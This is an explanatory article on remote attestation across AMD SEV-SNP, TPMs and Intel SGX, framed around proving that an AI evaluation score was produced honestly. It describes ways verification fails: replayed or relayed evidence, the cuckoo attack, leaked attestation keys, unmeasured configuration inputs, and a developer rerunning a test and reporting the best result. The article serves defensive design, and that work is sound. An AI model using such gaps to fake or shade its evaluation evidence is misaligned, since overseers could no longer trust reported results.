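# Remote attestation across hardware vendors and what it can prove about an AI evaluation

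## What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what software it has loaded and on what kind of hardware. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the machine's operator cannot read. The distant party checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. Companies that rent cloud servers use remote attestation before sending confidential data to them, and WhatsApp's phone app uses it before sending messages to Meta's servers for an AI model to summarise.

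The same procedure could help show how an AI evaluation score was produced. Suppose a developer announces that its model got 71 of 100 questions right on a safety test. A regulator or customer who has to act on that score will want to know whether it came from running this test code on this model, with nothing altered. They can't simply take the developer's word for it, because the developer owned the machines and ran the test.

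A signed log from the developer would not prove what system was tested. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that a signature shows which key signed a record, but not what state the machine was in. Someone could swap in a cheaper model or switch off a safety filter, and the log would still carry a correct signature. A report that the test software produces about itself is no better evidence. *Attestation* (Guttman, Herzog and colleagues, 2008), a report by researchers at MITRE and the US National Security Agency (NSA), observed that relying on such a report assumes the software can be trusted, which is the point in doubt, so something separate has to examine the software.

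On a modern server, that separate component is part of the processor. It manages an enclave, any environment that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's system software. An enclave may hold a single process or a whole virtual machine. Engineers call the second kind a confidential VM.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Change one byte of the input and the output changes beyond recognition, and for a good function such as SHA-384 nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A measurement is a hash of the code and settings that an enclave has loaded. AMD's technology for confidential VMs, SEV-SNP, builds its measurement one page of memory at a time. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, give the rule, which in simplified form is

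D(i+1) = SHA-384( D(i), SHA-384(page), address, page type, permissions )

where D(i) is the running value after i pages and the last value is the measurement. Because every step takes in the previous result, the same pages in a different order, or at different addresses, give a different measurement.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A machine signs statements about itself with a private key called its attestation key. A correct signature means little until the checker has reason to believe that the public key belongs to a real chip. A certificate provides that reason. It is a statement, signed with another key, that identifies the owner of a public key. AMD uses a root key to certify an intermediate key for each processor family, and uses the intermediate key to certify the attestation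 key of a particular chip at a particular firmware version. Someone who already holds AMD's root public key can follow this chain of certificates to any AMD chip that supports attestation.

### One exchange

The developer's server is the attester, and the party that checks it is the verifier. The test code runs in an enclave on the server.

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number n, the nonce, and sends it to the attester.
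2. The test code, having loaded the model's weights, put the questions and counted the score, computes d = H(hash of the weights, hash of the questions, score), where H is a hash function. It passes n and d to the signing hardware.
3. The hardware already holds the measurement m from the enclave's launch. It signs (m, n, d) with the attestation key, and the attester returns m, d and the signature.
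4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate chain up to the vendor's root, and whether the vendor has revoked any certificate in the chain. It checks that the signature covers the n it sent, that the firmware's patch level is recent enough, and that m equals a reference value, the measurement it expects for known, acceptable software.

The signed statement, called the evidence, contains more than (m, n, d) in practice. An AMD attestation report is about a kilobyte long and also lists firmware versions, security settings and usually a chip ID, which is unique to one processor. The caller can fill only 64 bytes of the report, and n and d must both fit in that space, so software that needs to include more data puts a hash of a longer document there.

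For the regulator's question, d matters as much as m. The measurement m identifies the test code, but not the weights, which arrive after launch, or the score, which doesn't exist until the run is over. The test code puts a hash of the weights and score into d, which creates a binding, a cryptographic tie between the evidence and data outside it. If the developer later reports 91 instead of 71, the verifier recomputes the hash and gets a value that doesn't match d.

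### What an attacker gains from a missing check

If the verifier skips the signature, anyone can write false evidence by hand, because the measurement of published test code is public. If it checks the signature but not the certificate chain, a forger can sign the evidence with their own key pair, which takes a fraction of a second to generate. Asad and colleagues warn that a verifier will also accept a false root certificate from whoever controls the network if it downloads AMD's root during the check without comparing it to a stored copy.

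Revocation matters because attestation keys can leak, and some have. Researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their attestation keys. Asad and colleagues note that this is enough to forge evidence at any patch level on the affected chips. A vendor that learns of a leaked key can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, but this protects only verifiers that fetch the list.

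The nonce provides freshness, the assurance that evidence is current. Without it, an attacker can save evidence from a machine in good order, corrupt the machine, and send the old evidence. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) gives this replay attack as the reason for having a nonce. A verifier can appear to check freshness without doing so, as Sokolov found in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier. Veraison generated a nonce for every session and copied it into its result, but the module he was using for evidence from TPMs (separate security chips) never compared that nonce with the one inside the evidence, so replayed evidence passed. After a one-line patch and a short policy rule, the same evidence passed in its own session and failed in a later one. Sokolov used a software emulation of a TPM, but this hardly weakens the finding because the fault was in the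 verifier. From the source code, he concluded that Veraison's other TPM module had the same gap, while its modules for AMD SEV-SNP and two Arm designs did compare the nonce.

Meta's engineers had also left out the nonce in WhatsApp's summarising service. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm Trail of Bits' review of the service before launch. Without the nonce, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its evidence and connection keys and run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely, and every client would have trusted it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the missing nonce as one of eight high-severity findings, out of 28 in total. Meta now puts a random value from the client's side of each connection into the evidence.

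A verifier that ignores the patch level will accept a valid signature from a genuine chip even if its old firmware lets an attacker into the enclave. WhatsApp's client checked the patch level, but it used the value the firmware reported in the evidence, and an attacker who controls the firmware can report any value. Meta fixed this by reading the patch level from the chip's certificate, which AMD signs.

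Even if every other check passes, an attestation doesn't show that the real test ran unless someone compares the measurement m with a reference value. A genuine, fully patched chip will also measure a ten-line program that prints "71" and sign the result.

### Who does what

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for remote attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). It names roles but doesn't specify which company or machine fills them.

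| Role | Task | In the evaluation example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The developer's server |
| Verifier | Checks evidence and issues an attestation result | An auditor's checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | AMD, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Whoever publishes the test code |

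An endorsement, in this vocabulary, is a signed statement vouching for an attester's abilities, most often the vendor's statement that an attestation key is inside genuine hardware. When no evidence describes a component, the verifier must rely entirely on endorsements to trust it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust. Nothing beneath it can confirm the vendor's statement.

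The root of trust is part of a larger set called the trusted computing base (TCB). *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) defines the TCB as the hardware and software that one needs to trust. For an AMD confidential VM, this includes the processor, its microcode, the firmware of the small security processor on the same die, and the software inside the VM. The main attraction is that it excludes the cloud operator's hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the customer exchanges trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. If AMD mishandles its root keys, no check by the verifier will reveal it.

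One organisation may play several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose of attestation. A developer that supplies the reference values for its own evaluation can prove only that it ran the program it chose. To learn more, the regulator needs a reference value from someone who has read the test code and can compute m from it independently. Asad and colleagues add that this requires every build of the code to be identical to the last byte, since a single different timestamp inside a file changes the measurement.

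### Passport and background check

Evidence and results can travel by two routes, and Birkholz and colleagues name them after everyday procedures. In the passport model the attester obtains a result and carries it around, as a traveller carries a document from a passport office:

attester → *evidence* → verifier → *result* → attester → *result* → relying party

In the background-check model the relying party makes the enquiry, as an employer does with an applicant's former employers:

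attester → *evidence* → relying party → *evidence* → verifier → *result* → relying party

Either way, the verifier signs the result, and the relying party has to trust that one verifier instead of every chip vendor. This is convenient when evaluations run on several makes of hardware, because the verifier can translate each vendor's evidence into a vendor-neutral result, for which standard formats exist. But a fault in the verifier affects everyone who relies on it, as the replay gap in Veraison would have. Guttman and colleagues sketched a similar go-between in 2008, mainly for privacy. A customer's antivirus company would inspect the customer's computer and tell the internet provider only that it was safe. In the background-check model, though, the relying party handles the evidence itself, including whatever it discloses about the machine.

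The passport model suits a published score because many people will want to rely on one run. But the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept, and the nonce proves only that the hardware signed after the verifier chose n. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older. For example, evidence signed today can include a score from last month.

Omitting the nonce may be acceptable for a finished computation. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes evidence that ties a program to an audit's verdict and can be produced once and reused many times. It leaves out the nonce because the evidence is not meant to prove anything about a live session. The evidence does depend on the TCB staying sound. When a vendor discovers a vulnerability, it carries out TCB recovery, patching the platform and reissuing keys so that verifiers can tell patched machines from unpatched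 ones. Evidence from before the patch then fails verification, and someone has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine. This could be expensive for an evaluation that occupied a large cluster for days. A verifier working in the passport model also has to notify everyone who still holds the old result.

### What the evidence leaves open

Evidence shows what an enclave loaded at launch, but much can be loaded afterwards. On a typical AMD confidential VM, the measurement covers the boot firmware, the kernel, the initial files and the kernel's command line, but not disks mounted later, downloaded code, or anything that changes while the system runs. Trail of Bits found two dangerous unmeasured inputs in WhatsApp's service. An insider at Meta could have used a configuration file, loaded after the measurement, to make the enclave run extra code. A malicious host could have gained access to the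 enclave's memory by falsifying the tables that describe the machine's devices to the operating system. In both cases the evidence would have passed every check. Meta restricted what the file may contain and made the tables part of the measured boot process. Model weights are also normally loaded after the measurement, so the test code in the example has to hash them itself.

A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is any good. Asad and colleagues describe this as "identity, not behavior". A chip will accurately measure an image that contains a backdoor. If the test code marks blank answers as correct, attestation will prove that this code, unaltered, produced the score. The exchange also doesn't show how many times the test was run. A developer could run it ten times in ten enclaves, give each the same nonce, and send only the evidence for the best run.

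A chip ID distinguishes one processor from another but contains no information about where the processor is or who has it. WhatsApp's clients originally accepted any genuine SEV-SNP processor. An attacker could therefore have impersonated the service with a chip compromised elsewhere, according to heise's *Writing Help*, a news report on the audits. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs. Birkholz and colleagues similarly suggest that a verifier trust only particular devices in a known, secure place. Even a list of approved chips doesn't rule out a relay attack, in which someone passes off genuine evidence from one machine as evidence about another.

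Physical possession of the machine matters because AMD's guarantees assume that the host will not physically attack it. Asad and colleagues describe the resulting compromise, in which the customer trusts the cloud company with the hardware but not with the software. This is tolerable when the company has a reputation to lose and no interest in the data. In an AI evaluation, however, the host may be the developer whose score is at stake, and the guarantees then depend on the party with the most to gain from a physical attack.

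Everything above also assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key, which became less certain in December 2026. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Neither the statement nor Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named the algorithms, though the centre's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

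Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, such as the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He infers that the larger P-384 may serve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and would have produced much the same list without any new attack. AMD signs its evidence with P-384, while the TPM module that Sokolov tested expects P-256. Hurst is right that the public wording fits both readings, but under either one a verifier should move to post-quantum signatures, which rest on different mathematics. Once someone can forge signatures on a given curve, they can produce evidence for an evaluation that never took place, with any nonce they like, so a verifier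 can tell genuine stored evidence from a forgery only if someone made a trustworthy record of the original beforehand.

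## Secure coprocessors and the TPM, 1997–2010

Engineers had built most of the pieces of that exchange by 2004, and by 2008 researchers had found several ways it fails. The work began with the more modest problem of stopping a computer from running altered software at startup.

### Secure boot

A PC starts by running firmware, the BIOS, from a chip on its motherboard. The BIOS loads a short program from the disk, and that program loads the operating system's kernel. In the 1990s no program in this sequence checked the next one, so a single altered program could tamper with everything that ran after it. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1997), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, described AEGIS, a modified BIOS that added the missing checks. Each program hashes the next one before handing over control and compares the hash with a signed value. If I(i) means that the software at level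 i is intact, and V(i) is the check that level i performs, the ideal sequence is

I(0) = true

I(i+1) = I(i) and V(i) accepts level i+1

AEGIS does not check the small part of the BIOS that runs first. Arbaugh and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not or would not replace it. They estimated that the checks AEGIS does perform would add about 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a 90 MHz Pentium. If a program fails its check, AEGIS fetches a good copy from an expansion card or a trusted machine on the network.

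AEGIS protects the owner of the machine but produces no evidence for anyone else, because a PC without AEGIS could send a remote party the same messages. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) adds that secure boot would not satisfy remote parties because their requirements differ and the machine can enforce only one list of permitted software. Trusted boot instead lets any software run but records what ran, and each verifier decides whether the record is acceptable.

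### Outbound authentication on the IBM 4758

IBM was meanwhile designing a computer to stay secure in an adversary's possession. The IBM 4758 was an expansion card with its own processor, about as powerful as an Intel 486, and circuits that destroyed its secrets when they detected tampering. Outside developers could write programs for it, such as an auction that kept bids secret from the card's owner. A remote bidder needed to know that the responses came from that program, running on an untampered card. *Outbound authentication for programmable secure coprocessors* (Smith, 2004) describes how IBM's team solved this problem.

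Giving each card one certified key pair for life, the obvious solution, fails as soon as someone updates the software. Suppose version 1 of a program has a serious flaw and version 2 repairs it. If both versions can use the same key, a verifier can't distinguish a repaired card from one that still runs version 1 but reports version 2. The problem is just as bad if the verifier trusts version 1 but not version 2. Once a signed update command exists, every card is suspect, because any of them may have installed it.

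Smith proved that a card's certificates must name all the software that could have misused its key. Otherwise, two cards could present identical certificates even though only software the verifier trusts could ever have reached the key on one, while untrusted software could have read the key on the other. The verifier would have to accept both cards or reject both, and either way it would be wrong about one of them.

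The 4758 had four layers of software. Layer 0 was permanent start-up code, Layer 1 loaded and updated the other software, Layer 2 was the operating system, and Layer 3 was the application. The keys followed the layers:

| Key | Who certifies it | When the card replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 key | IBM's factory, then each version of Layer 1 for its successor | When Layer 1 changes |
| Layer 2 key | Layer 1 | When any software in Layers 1 to 3 changes |
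| Application key | Layer 2 | At the next software change, or when an update wipes the application's secrets, as the application chooses |

During an update of Layer 1, the old version generates a key pair for the new one, signs a certificate that names both versions, and destroys its own private key, so the new version can't sign as the old one. A corrupt old version could still violate this procedure, but its name stays in the certificate chain, and a verifier that distrusts it can reject the card.

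Layer 2's key changes so often because Smith's team did not rely on the operating system to keep out a hostile application. If the key outlived an application, the next application might break into the operating system and use the key to sign as the previous one.

IBM could not count on any contact with a card after it left the factory, so it had no way to revoke keys. The chain therefore had to contain enough history for a verifier to reconsider later whether to trust a card, which Smith calls the "right of retroactive paranoia." A verifier that learns of a bad version can check whether a card ever ran it while holding the secrets in question. AMD's certificates address part of the same problem by tying an attestation key to one firmware version, but they don't list earlier versions.

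IBM's team also chose not to provide a function that would check the whole chain automatically, because an experienced application designer had warned them that nobody would then look at the details. Smith later regretted the lack of a trustworthy clock and IBM's use of its own certificate format. A verifier working across vendors still has to deal with vendor-specific certificate formats.

### The Trusted Platform Module

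A tamper-responding card was too expensive for ordinary PCs, so an industry consortium, now called the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), specified a cheaper chip for the motherboard, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) attributes the lower cost partly to a decision to protect the TPM against software attacks only. A TPM is therefore not trustworthy when an attacker has physical possession of it.

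The main processor runs all the software and sends measurements to the TPM, which stores them in platform configuration registers (PCRs). No software can write a chosen value into a PCR. Restarting the machine sets it to zero, and the only other permitted change is the extend operation:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here m is the new measurement, || joins two values end to end, and H is a hash function, SHA-1 in the original TPM. This chaining, which AMD's page-by-page measurement also uses, lets one register summarise a log of any length.

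A toy version is small enough to work by hand. Let H multiply the old value by 7, add m and keep the last two digits. Three programs start in turn:

| Program | m | Calculation | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 7 × 42 + 17 = 311 | 11 |
| Kernel | 63 | 7 × 11 + 63 = 140 | 40 |

The TPM signs the final value, 40, together with the verifier's nonce. The machine sends the log with the signed value, and the verifier repeats the sums. If someone has removed the boot loader from the log, the verifier gets 57 instead of 40. If someone has swapped the boot loader and the kernel, it gets 16.

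Suppose the machine loaded a malicious kernel with measurement 88, which leaves the PCR at 65. The kernel can replace 88 with 63 in the log, but it can't undo the extend operation, which the boot loader performed before the kernel ran. To bring the PCR to 40, the kernel would have to extend it again with a suitable value m. This is easy in the toy version, where m = 85 works, but with SHA-1 finding m would take around 2^160 attempts.

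This arithmetic protects measurements only once they reach the TPM. The first piece of firmware has to measure the next one correctly, but nothing measures the first piece, so its integrity has to be assumed, as in AEGIS.

A TPM uses two kinds of key to turn a PCR value into evidence. Each TPM has one endorsement key, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that this key belongs to a genuine TPM. The chip signs its evidence with what the TCG calls attestation identity keys, which it generates itself. Their private halves never leave the chip unencrypted.

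The first TPM specifications contained mistakes. *Security Evaluation of Scenarios Based on the TCG’s TPM Specification* (2007) used a verification tool to model sequences of TPM commands for secure boot, storage, attestation and data migration. It documented a variety of problems, and the TCG corrected the specification in response.

### Measuring a running Linux system

The TCG's rules for measuring a PC stopped at the boot loader. A running operating system is much harder to measure because it keeps loading programs, libraries and scripts in an unpredictable order. Sailer and colleagues, at IBM, modified the Linux kernel to hash each program, library and kernel module before it runs. The kernel adds the hash to a list in memory and extends a PCR with it. They also modified the command shell to request measurements of the scripts it runs, because the kernel can't distinguish a script from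 any other file that a program reads.

To test the system, they installed a rootkit, software that hides an intruder, on a measured machine. The original list had one entry for the system's logging program, at number 110. After the attack, the list also had entry 525 for that program, with a different hash, because the rootkit had replaced it. An intruder could delete entry 525, but the list would then no longer match the PCR.

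The overhead was small. Over 99.9% of checks were of unchanged files that the kernel had already measured, and these took 0.08 microseconds each. A new file took about five milliseconds, mostly because the TPM was slow. When the kernel detected something that might make its measurements wrong, such as a program writing directly to kernel memory, it extended the PCR with a random number and discarded the number. After that, no list could match the PCR until the machine restarted.

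Sailer and colleagues also found that a machine could appear healthy in checks before and after an important transaction, even if someone had compromised it in between and then restarted it to clear the PCRs. They proposed adding to the list a TPM counter that goes up at every restart. If the machine has not restarted, the list from the second check must begin with the whole list from the first. An evaluation that runs for days would need a similar safeguard if the verifier asked for evidence only at the start and the end.

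The lists were short, with no more than 500 entries on one author's workstation and about 250 on a typical web server. Sailer and colleagues concluded that recording all running software was "surprisingly tractable". This is true of producing the list, but the verifier also has to know which hashes are acceptable. If each of 500 files has three acceptable versions, there are 3^500 acceptable combinations, a number with 239 digits, even before counting different load orders. The verifier therefore can't store every acceptable PCR value and has to look up each entry in the list.

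The lookup table never stays complete. Every software update adds hashes, and every newly discovered vulnerability turns some good hashes into bad ones. An unknown hash may come from an attack or from a recent update. Verifiers usually build a separate table for each Linux distribution by measuring a clean machine. Firmware varies so much that some verifiers instead record whatever each machine first reports, so firmware that is already compromised becomes the reference.

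Configuration files are even harder to verify because they legitimately differ between machines. Sailer and colleagues pointed out that even a web server's configuration file with the expected hash proves little, since a command-line option can make the server read another file. The verifier has no expected hash for data that changes constantly, such as a database of orders. A later section covers the further problems caused by changes to software after it loads.

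### Direct anonymous attestation

If a TPM signed all its evidence with its endorsement key, every website that asked for evidence could recognise the computer, and websites could combine their records of its owner. The TCG's first solution was a go-between called a privacy certification authority. *Mutual Remote Attestation* (2012) explains that this authority is assumed to know the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. The authority checks a TPM's endorsement key and certifies a newly generated attestation key. A computer can show a different attestation key to each website, but the authority can connect them all, so the owner loses anonymity if the authority shares its records with the websites. The authority also has to be available whenever a TPM needs a new attestation key.

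Brickell, Camenisch and Chen removed this weakness in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004), and the TCG added their scheme to TPM 1.2. The TPM chooses a secret number f. An issuer, perhaps the manufacturer, checks the endorsement key once and signs f without seeing it. The TPM can then give any verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a secret signed by the issuer and reveals nothing else. The TPM randomises each proof, so the issuer can't recognise the chip, even by working with the verifier.

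Perfect anonymity would also protect a broken chip. The scheme therefore attaches a pseudonym to each proof, in simplified form

N = ζ^f mod p

where p is a public prime and ζ (zeta) is a public base. If someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can compute ζ^f for themselves and reject any proof with a matching N. The choice of ζ determines how much a verifier can learn about honest chips. With a new random base each time, it can't link two visits by the same TPM. With a base computed from the verifier's own name, it can recognise a returning TPM but can't compare notes with another verifier.

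The original paper included a security proof, but researchers later found problems through formal analysis. Backes, Maffei and Unruh (2008) analysed a simplified version with an automated tool and discovered an attack that the proof had not covered. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015) found a privacy flaw. The TPM computed its pseudonym the same way when it enrolled with the issuer and when it later signed for a verifier. If the issuer and verifier used the same name, the pseudonyms matched, and an observer could link the supposedly anonymous signature to the enrolment. Both groups proposed repairs and proved the repaired protocols secure in their models.

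TPM 2.0 replaced the original scheme with faster versions based on elliptic curves, but its new commands had faults. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that the published security proofs for this interface were wrong. The interface also let the host computer choose values for the TPM to combine with its secret key. This weakened the key, and someone who later took over the host could use the same commands to work out which old signatures the TPM had made. Earlier proposed fixes would have let a malicious TPM leak information through its signatures, so Camenisch and colleagues designed different changes.

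Direct anonymous attestation is designed to hide which TPM signed. That suits a person visiting websites but poorly suits an AI evaluation, where the regulator wants to know exactly which machine ran the test. Parno noted that hiding the signer also allows an attacker to substitute one TPM for another.

### Relayed evidence

Sailer and colleagues had assumed that the machine would send its evidence over a connection protected by SSL, the predecessor of TLS. SSL encrypts the connection and proves that the server holds the private key for a particular domain name. The TPM's evidence proves that some machine is running acceptable software. Two years later, *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006) showed that the server holding the key and the machine described by the evidence could be different machines.

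A compromised server can prove its identity over SSL with its own key, then pass the client's nonce to a healthy server and return that server's evidence. Every signature is genuine and the evidence is fresh, so the client sends its data to the compromised server. Running the attestation inside the encrypted connection does not prevent this, because the compromised server is at the other end.

Their first repair was to extend a PCR with a hash of the server's SSL key or certificate. If the compromised server relays the healthy server's evidence, the client can see that the key in the evidence doesn't match the key used for the connection. This works only if the measured software on the healthy machine never records another party's key.

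Goldman and colleagues then considered an attacker who steals the SSL private key. The usual response is to revoke the certificate, but browsers at the time did not check revocation lists, and the lists kept growing. They proposed another certificate tying the server's domain name to its TPM's attestation key. They concluded that a stolen SSL key would then be useless, because the thief would still lack the attestation key, which stays inside the TPM.

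This conclusion is too strong. The thief doesn't need a copy of the attestation key as long as the real server still answers requests for evidence. The thief can relay the client's nonce to that server, which will return evidence that contains the correct SSL key and is signed by the correct TPM. An administrator who can read the SSL key from the server's disk could do the same. The repair is sound only if the private key is generated inside the measured software and cannot leave it.

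Because the evidence included the SSL key, the server no longer needed to buy a certificate for it. Goldman and colleagues suggested that the server sign its own, which would be convenient in data centres that constantly create and delete virtual machines. A privileged virtual machine with access to the TPM would issue certificates to the others and record each one in the PCR. To revoke a certificate, the privileged machine would record it again, marked as no longer valid. Clients would have to request new evidence to learn of the revocation.

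Stumpf, Tafreschi and colleagues (2006), in *A Robust Integrity Reporting Protocol for Remote Attestation*, described the same failure as a masquerading attack. They traced it to the fact that attestation provides no way of setting up a secure channel. Their protocol combined the two using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and both derive a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't compute. The server chooses a random secret a, and its TPM signs

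(PCR, H(n, g^a))

where n is the verifier's nonce and g^a is the server's public value. The verifier encrypts everything that follows with the resulting key. A machine in the middle can pass the messages along but can't read them, because it doesn't know a. The server chooses a new a for every connection, so a stolen long-term key no longer helps.

The protocol can be attacked because a TPM will sign any short value that software gives it. If the healthy machine also runs a second attestation service, which asks the TPM to sign whatever nonce a caller sends, an attacker can send it a hash of n and the attacker's own public value. The hash looks like a random number, and the resulting evidence satisfies the verifier. The protocol is safe only if no approved software on the machine will have the TPM sign such a value for an outsider. In 2026, researchers were still finding ways to separate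 evidence from its connection in protocols that combine attestation with TLS.

### The cuckoo attack

In 2008 Parno, then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how a user can tell which TPM they are communicating with. In his example, Alice checks a computer with a small trusted device, but malware on the computer forwards the device's requests to a TPM in the attacker's machine. That TPM is genuine, has a valid endorsement certificate and reports approved software. Alice concludes that the computer in front of her is safe and types in her secrets. Parno called this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

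Binding the evidence to a connection does not solve this problem. Alice would get a secure connection to the attacker's machine, and the attacker can break the protections of that machine's TPM because he physically possesses it. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help either, since it shows only that the key belongs to some TPM.

Parno expressed the situation in formal logic. Alice vouches for the physical security of her own computer. One of the rules in the model is that if a computer reports that a certain TPM is inside it, then the TPM is inside it. When malware reports the attacker's TPM, it follows that the TPM is in Alice's secure computer and can be trusted. But the same TPM is also in the attacker's insecure machine and can't be trusted. To remove the contradiction, Alice needs some better reason than the computer's own report for believing that a TPM is inside it. Parno went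 through the possible repairs:

| Repair | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the network | The attacker can extract the key from their own TPM beforehand and put it in the malware |
| Require a fast reply, to rule out a distant TPM | A TPM takes half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times |
| Detect malware by timing calculations | Needs the network disconnected and exact knowledge of the hardware |
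| Add a port wired directly to the TPM | Needs new hardware across the industry |
| Add a button that starts trusted code | Fails if Alice connects her device before pressing it |
| Print a hash of the TPM's key on the case | Someone can replace the label |
| Have the firmware display the key at start-up | Many motherboards did not protect their firmware |
| Have a third party certify which machine contains the TPM | The third party has to find this out too |

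He thought that a dedicated port would be the most secure repair but that manufacturers were unlikely to add one. Of the repairs that seemed practical, he preferred the printed hash, written as letters and digits so that a simple device could check it. He found none of the repairs fully satisfactory.

Alice can see her computer and vouch for its physical security, but a regulator checking an AI evaluation may never visit the data centre. The regulator can't read a printed label remotely, so someone else must record which attestation key belongs to which machine and watch over the machine afterwards. One response to the recent attacks on server memory is to use certificates that name the organisation responsible for a machine, which revives the third-party option in Parno's list.

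### Properties instead of hashes

Two proposals in 2004 were meant to end verifiers' reliance on lists of hashes. Goldman and colleagues later gave scalability as the reason, because with hash lists a machine has to report every program it loads and every setting that might affect security. A bank, for example, wants to know that a customer's computer keeps other programs away from the banking software, but doesn't need to know which of a thousand kernel versions does so.

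In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed placing a trusted language virtual machine, the kind of program that runs Java code, between the hardware and the application. The TPM would measure the virtual machine in the usual way, and the virtual machine would then examine the application and report on its behaviour. It could also run tests at the verifier's request. An update to the application would not matter as long as the new version still passed. The verifier would still need a hash for the virtual machine and have to trust its tests, but keeping track of one program is much easier than keeping track of hundreds.

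In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble also worried about how companies might use hashes. A large content provider could refuse to serve any computer whose hashes showed a competitor's operating system. A user who installed a security patch could lose access to data locked to the old hash. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a third party examine each software configuration and sign a certificate stating which properties it has. A trusted service on the user's computer would match the measured configuration with a certificate and tell the verifier only about the properties.

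The third party is hard to avoid because a hash identifies a kernel but doesn't show whether it keeps programs apart, so someone has to examine the kernel. If the verifier does it, the verifier must again maintain a list of hashes. If someone else does it, the verifier has to trust that person's competence and honesty, and has to learn promptly when a new vulnerability makes a certificate wrong. Hiding the configuration increases this dependence because the verifier can't check the certifier's work. Haldar and colleagues avoided an outside certifier only for properties that a program can test automatically.

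In an AI evaluation, the auditor who reads the test code is the third party. The regulator can depend less on one auditor by requiring the hash and source code to be public, so that a second auditor can repeat the work. Sadeghi and Stüble's privacy goal rules this out, but a developer that wants others to believe its score has less reason to hide the test software than a private person has to hide what is on their computer.

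Several of the MITRE and NSA researchers behind the 2008 report on attestation also worked on *Principles of Remote Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2011), which lists five requirements:

- Fresh information: evidence should describe the running system, not just the files on its disk.
- Comprehensive information: the measuring tools should be able to examine all of the system's internal state.
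- Constrained disclosure: the attester should control which verifier receives which measurements.
- Semantic explicitness: evidence should have a stated logical meaning, so that a verifier can combine several pieces and draw conclusions.
- Trustworthy mechanism: the verifier should receive evidence about the attestation system itself.

The requirements for comprehensive information and constrained disclosure conflict, and Coker and colleagues left the balance to each system's policy. A TPM with Sailer's list fully satisfies neither requirement. It records files as they load but misses later changes in memory, and it gives the complete list to any verifier it answers. Property certificates do better on disclosure, and also on meaning, because a verifier can reason about a statement such as "keeps programs apart". They do worse on the last requirement, since a TPM can measure the service that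 reports a property but not how carefully the certifier examined the software.

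## Intel SGX and its leaked attestation keys, 2013–2025

A TPM gives the verifier a list of everything a machine has loaded, often hundreds of entries. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) shortens that list to a single program. Intel engineers described the design in 2013, and the first processors with SGX appeared in 2015. An SGX enclave is a protected region inside an ordinary program. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS. The verifier has to trust only the code in the enclave, the processor with its microcode (low-level control code that Intel can update), and a few small enclaves that Intel writes and signs.

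Those small enclaves include the one that holds the attestation key. From 2018 onwards, researchers repeatedly got the key out.

### From local report to quote

SGX identifies an enclave by two hashes. MRENCLAVE is the measurement, a SHA-256 hash of the enclave's initial code and data. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key that verifies the enclave developer's signature. A verifier that checks only MRSIGNER accepts every enclave signed with that developer's key, including old versions with known flaws. For an AI evaluation, the verifier should check MRENCLAVE.

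van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2022 study better known as SGX.Fail, describe how an enclave proves its identity to a distant party:

1. The enclave asks the processor for a report. This contains both hashes and, as in AMD's report, 64 bytes of the enclave's choosing. The processor authenticates the report with a key that only Intel's quoting enclave, on the same machine, can obtain. This step is called local attestation because nobody outside the machine can check the report.
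2. The quoting enclave checks the report, which shows that it came from an enclave on this processor.
3. The quoting enclave copies the contents into a quote, Intel's name for evidence, and signs it with the machine's attestation key.
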